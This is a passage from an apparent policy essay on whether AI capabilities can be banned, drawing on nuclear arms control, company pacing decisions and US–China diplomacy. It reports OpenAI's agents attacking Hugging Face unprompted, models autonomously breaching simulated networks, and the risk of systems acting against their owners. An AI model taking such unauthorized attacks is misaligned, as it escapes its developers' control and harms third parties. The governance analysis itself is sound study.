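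The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a shock can briefly make large proposals possible again. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several describe the years just after 1945, when governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The main proposal, the American Baruch Plan, failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

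The attack on Hugging Face may have been a smaller shock of the same kind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack led OpenAI to pause its own training, and that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow automated AI research. They did not ask for a ban, but they wanted a way to slow the technology even though their careers depend on it.

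### The case for governing uses instead

Vaynman and Volpe suggested that when a technology is in the dead zone, states should try to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. A government could promise not to let software order a nuclear strike, or not to launch cyberattacks on hospitals, without letting anyone inspect its models. Such rules can come after investment because nobody has to give up the technology, just as states have banned attacks on civilians for decades without giving up guns.

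Kimball's proposals for nuclear command are mostly of this type. The nuclear powers would commit to human control of launches, build in automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI from taking steps towards escalation, and report regularly on how they use AI. They could agree to all this after adding AI to their command systems, though it would be cheaper to build in the firebreaks from the start.

The drawback, which Vaynman and Volpe acknowledged, is that others can respond only after somebody has broken the rule and done the damage. That may be tolerable for espionage or a minor cyberattack, but much less so for a pandemic. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, nobody would be able to respond.

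Rules on use also assume that a person decides how a capability is used. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A rule against such attacks would give OpenAI a reason to be careful, but it would not restrain a model that the company had failed to control.

Regulating how AI is used therefore seems right for nuclear launch, and is perhaps the best that states can now do about cyberattacks. It is a poor substitute for a ban on self-replication or superintelligence, because the danger there is what the system might do against its owner's wishes.

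### A capability that arrived during the discussion

*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The same month, the model became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

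The institute then built harder tests. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Nobody had planted a way in, and the models had no human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The test had important limits, since the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public would face those safeguards, and a real company might notice the attack.

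Even so, the best AI attackers went from breaching a weakly defended network to breaching a strongly defended one in less than eight months. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The time for a pre-emptive ban on this capability has almost certainly passed. Dodge and Hochberg report that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used an Anthropic product to carry out 80–90% of a spying campaign against about thirty targets, and broke into about four of them.

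A ban on AI that finds flaws in software may never have been possible. Finding these flaws was useful to companies and spies long before AI could do it, so governments would have had reasons to refuse a ban from the start.

### Companies that slowed down

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to work such as alignment, which means getting AI to behave as people intend. After training each new frontier model, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones.

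The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much difference these steps would make. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the training delay, during which Anthropic's other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimates for waiting periods are larger.

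| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic starts one training run six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for fully automated AI research |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on the same assumptions about how AI will speed up research, so they don't confirm each other.

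Anthropic's delay shows that a company with a lot of money at stake can slow down a little. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would accept a ban, because Anthropic lost little by delaying, much as Occidental Chemical lost little by refusing the Army's order in 1990. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely.

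Critics want much more than the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions by companies. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States is not far enough ahead of China to wait that long alone. Scher and colleagues put the American lead at about six months in 2025.

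Karpf asks why Amodei should set the pace when Anthropic is winning the race he wants to slow. The suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let companies work on safety without losing their commercial advantage or the American lead. That may make pacing acceptable in Washington and San Francisco, but China could see it as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

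### What Washington and Beijing have said

In February 2025 US Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. That July the US government published a plan for winning the AI race. Within days Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and an action plan for governing AI globally.

Dodge and Hochberg regard the Chinese proposals as a trap, because they think China wants arms control because it is behind and would cheat while the United States complied. They recommend denying China and its allies advanced chips, software and talent instead. Other scholars whom Hatz reviews expect a country that is behind to reject limits that would lock in its rival's lead. Both views can be right, since a country that is behind gains from a treaty that slows only the leader but loses from one that freezes the gap.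 Scher and colleagues propose a limit that would bring both countries down to the same level, and they acknowledge that the United States would give up more.

The American position has softened somewhat as investment has grown. Amodei notes that in September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He adds that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. These steps are small compared with a ban, but they are some evidence against the idea that governments only become less willing to cooperate as investment rises.

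Formal diplomacy has made less progress. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed all mention of AI from the draft text but still failed to agree on a final document. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (June 2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

### Private developers, shared models and speed

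Some lessons from weapons apply fairly directly to AI. States prefer narrow bans, which improves the prospects for a ban on AI control of nuclear launch. The American lead in testing made missiles with multiple warheads harder to ban, and the top companies' lead in automated AI research could likewise become an obstacle to a ban, even before that research is fully automated.

Fujimoto and Benz repeat three distinctions that other writers have drawn between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead its development, it is digital, and it advances much faster. The role of companies has an advantage, because a government can license or fine a company without first persuading its own generals. But companies compete with each other, so they have a reason to race even if no government wants a weapon.

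Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty used a neutron detector to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but the neutrons from their warheads differed. Inspectors have no similar tool for AI, because one model serves many uses. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers can't yet examine an AI model and prove to everyone's satisfaction what it will do. An AI treaty would have to rely on measuring things such as chips and electricity, or on testing each model's behaviour.

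The fast pace of AI development is the biggest problem for a ban. Weapons bans have taken anywhere from about a year to most of a century. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A treaty that listed dangerous models by name or score could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

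Scher and colleagues try to solve this by letting the parties change the limits after the treaty takes effect, and by requiring only a few governments to agree to a change. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that runs the agreement. They could tighten the rules quickly as methods improved, but other countries would have to trust two governments that are racing to build the technology.
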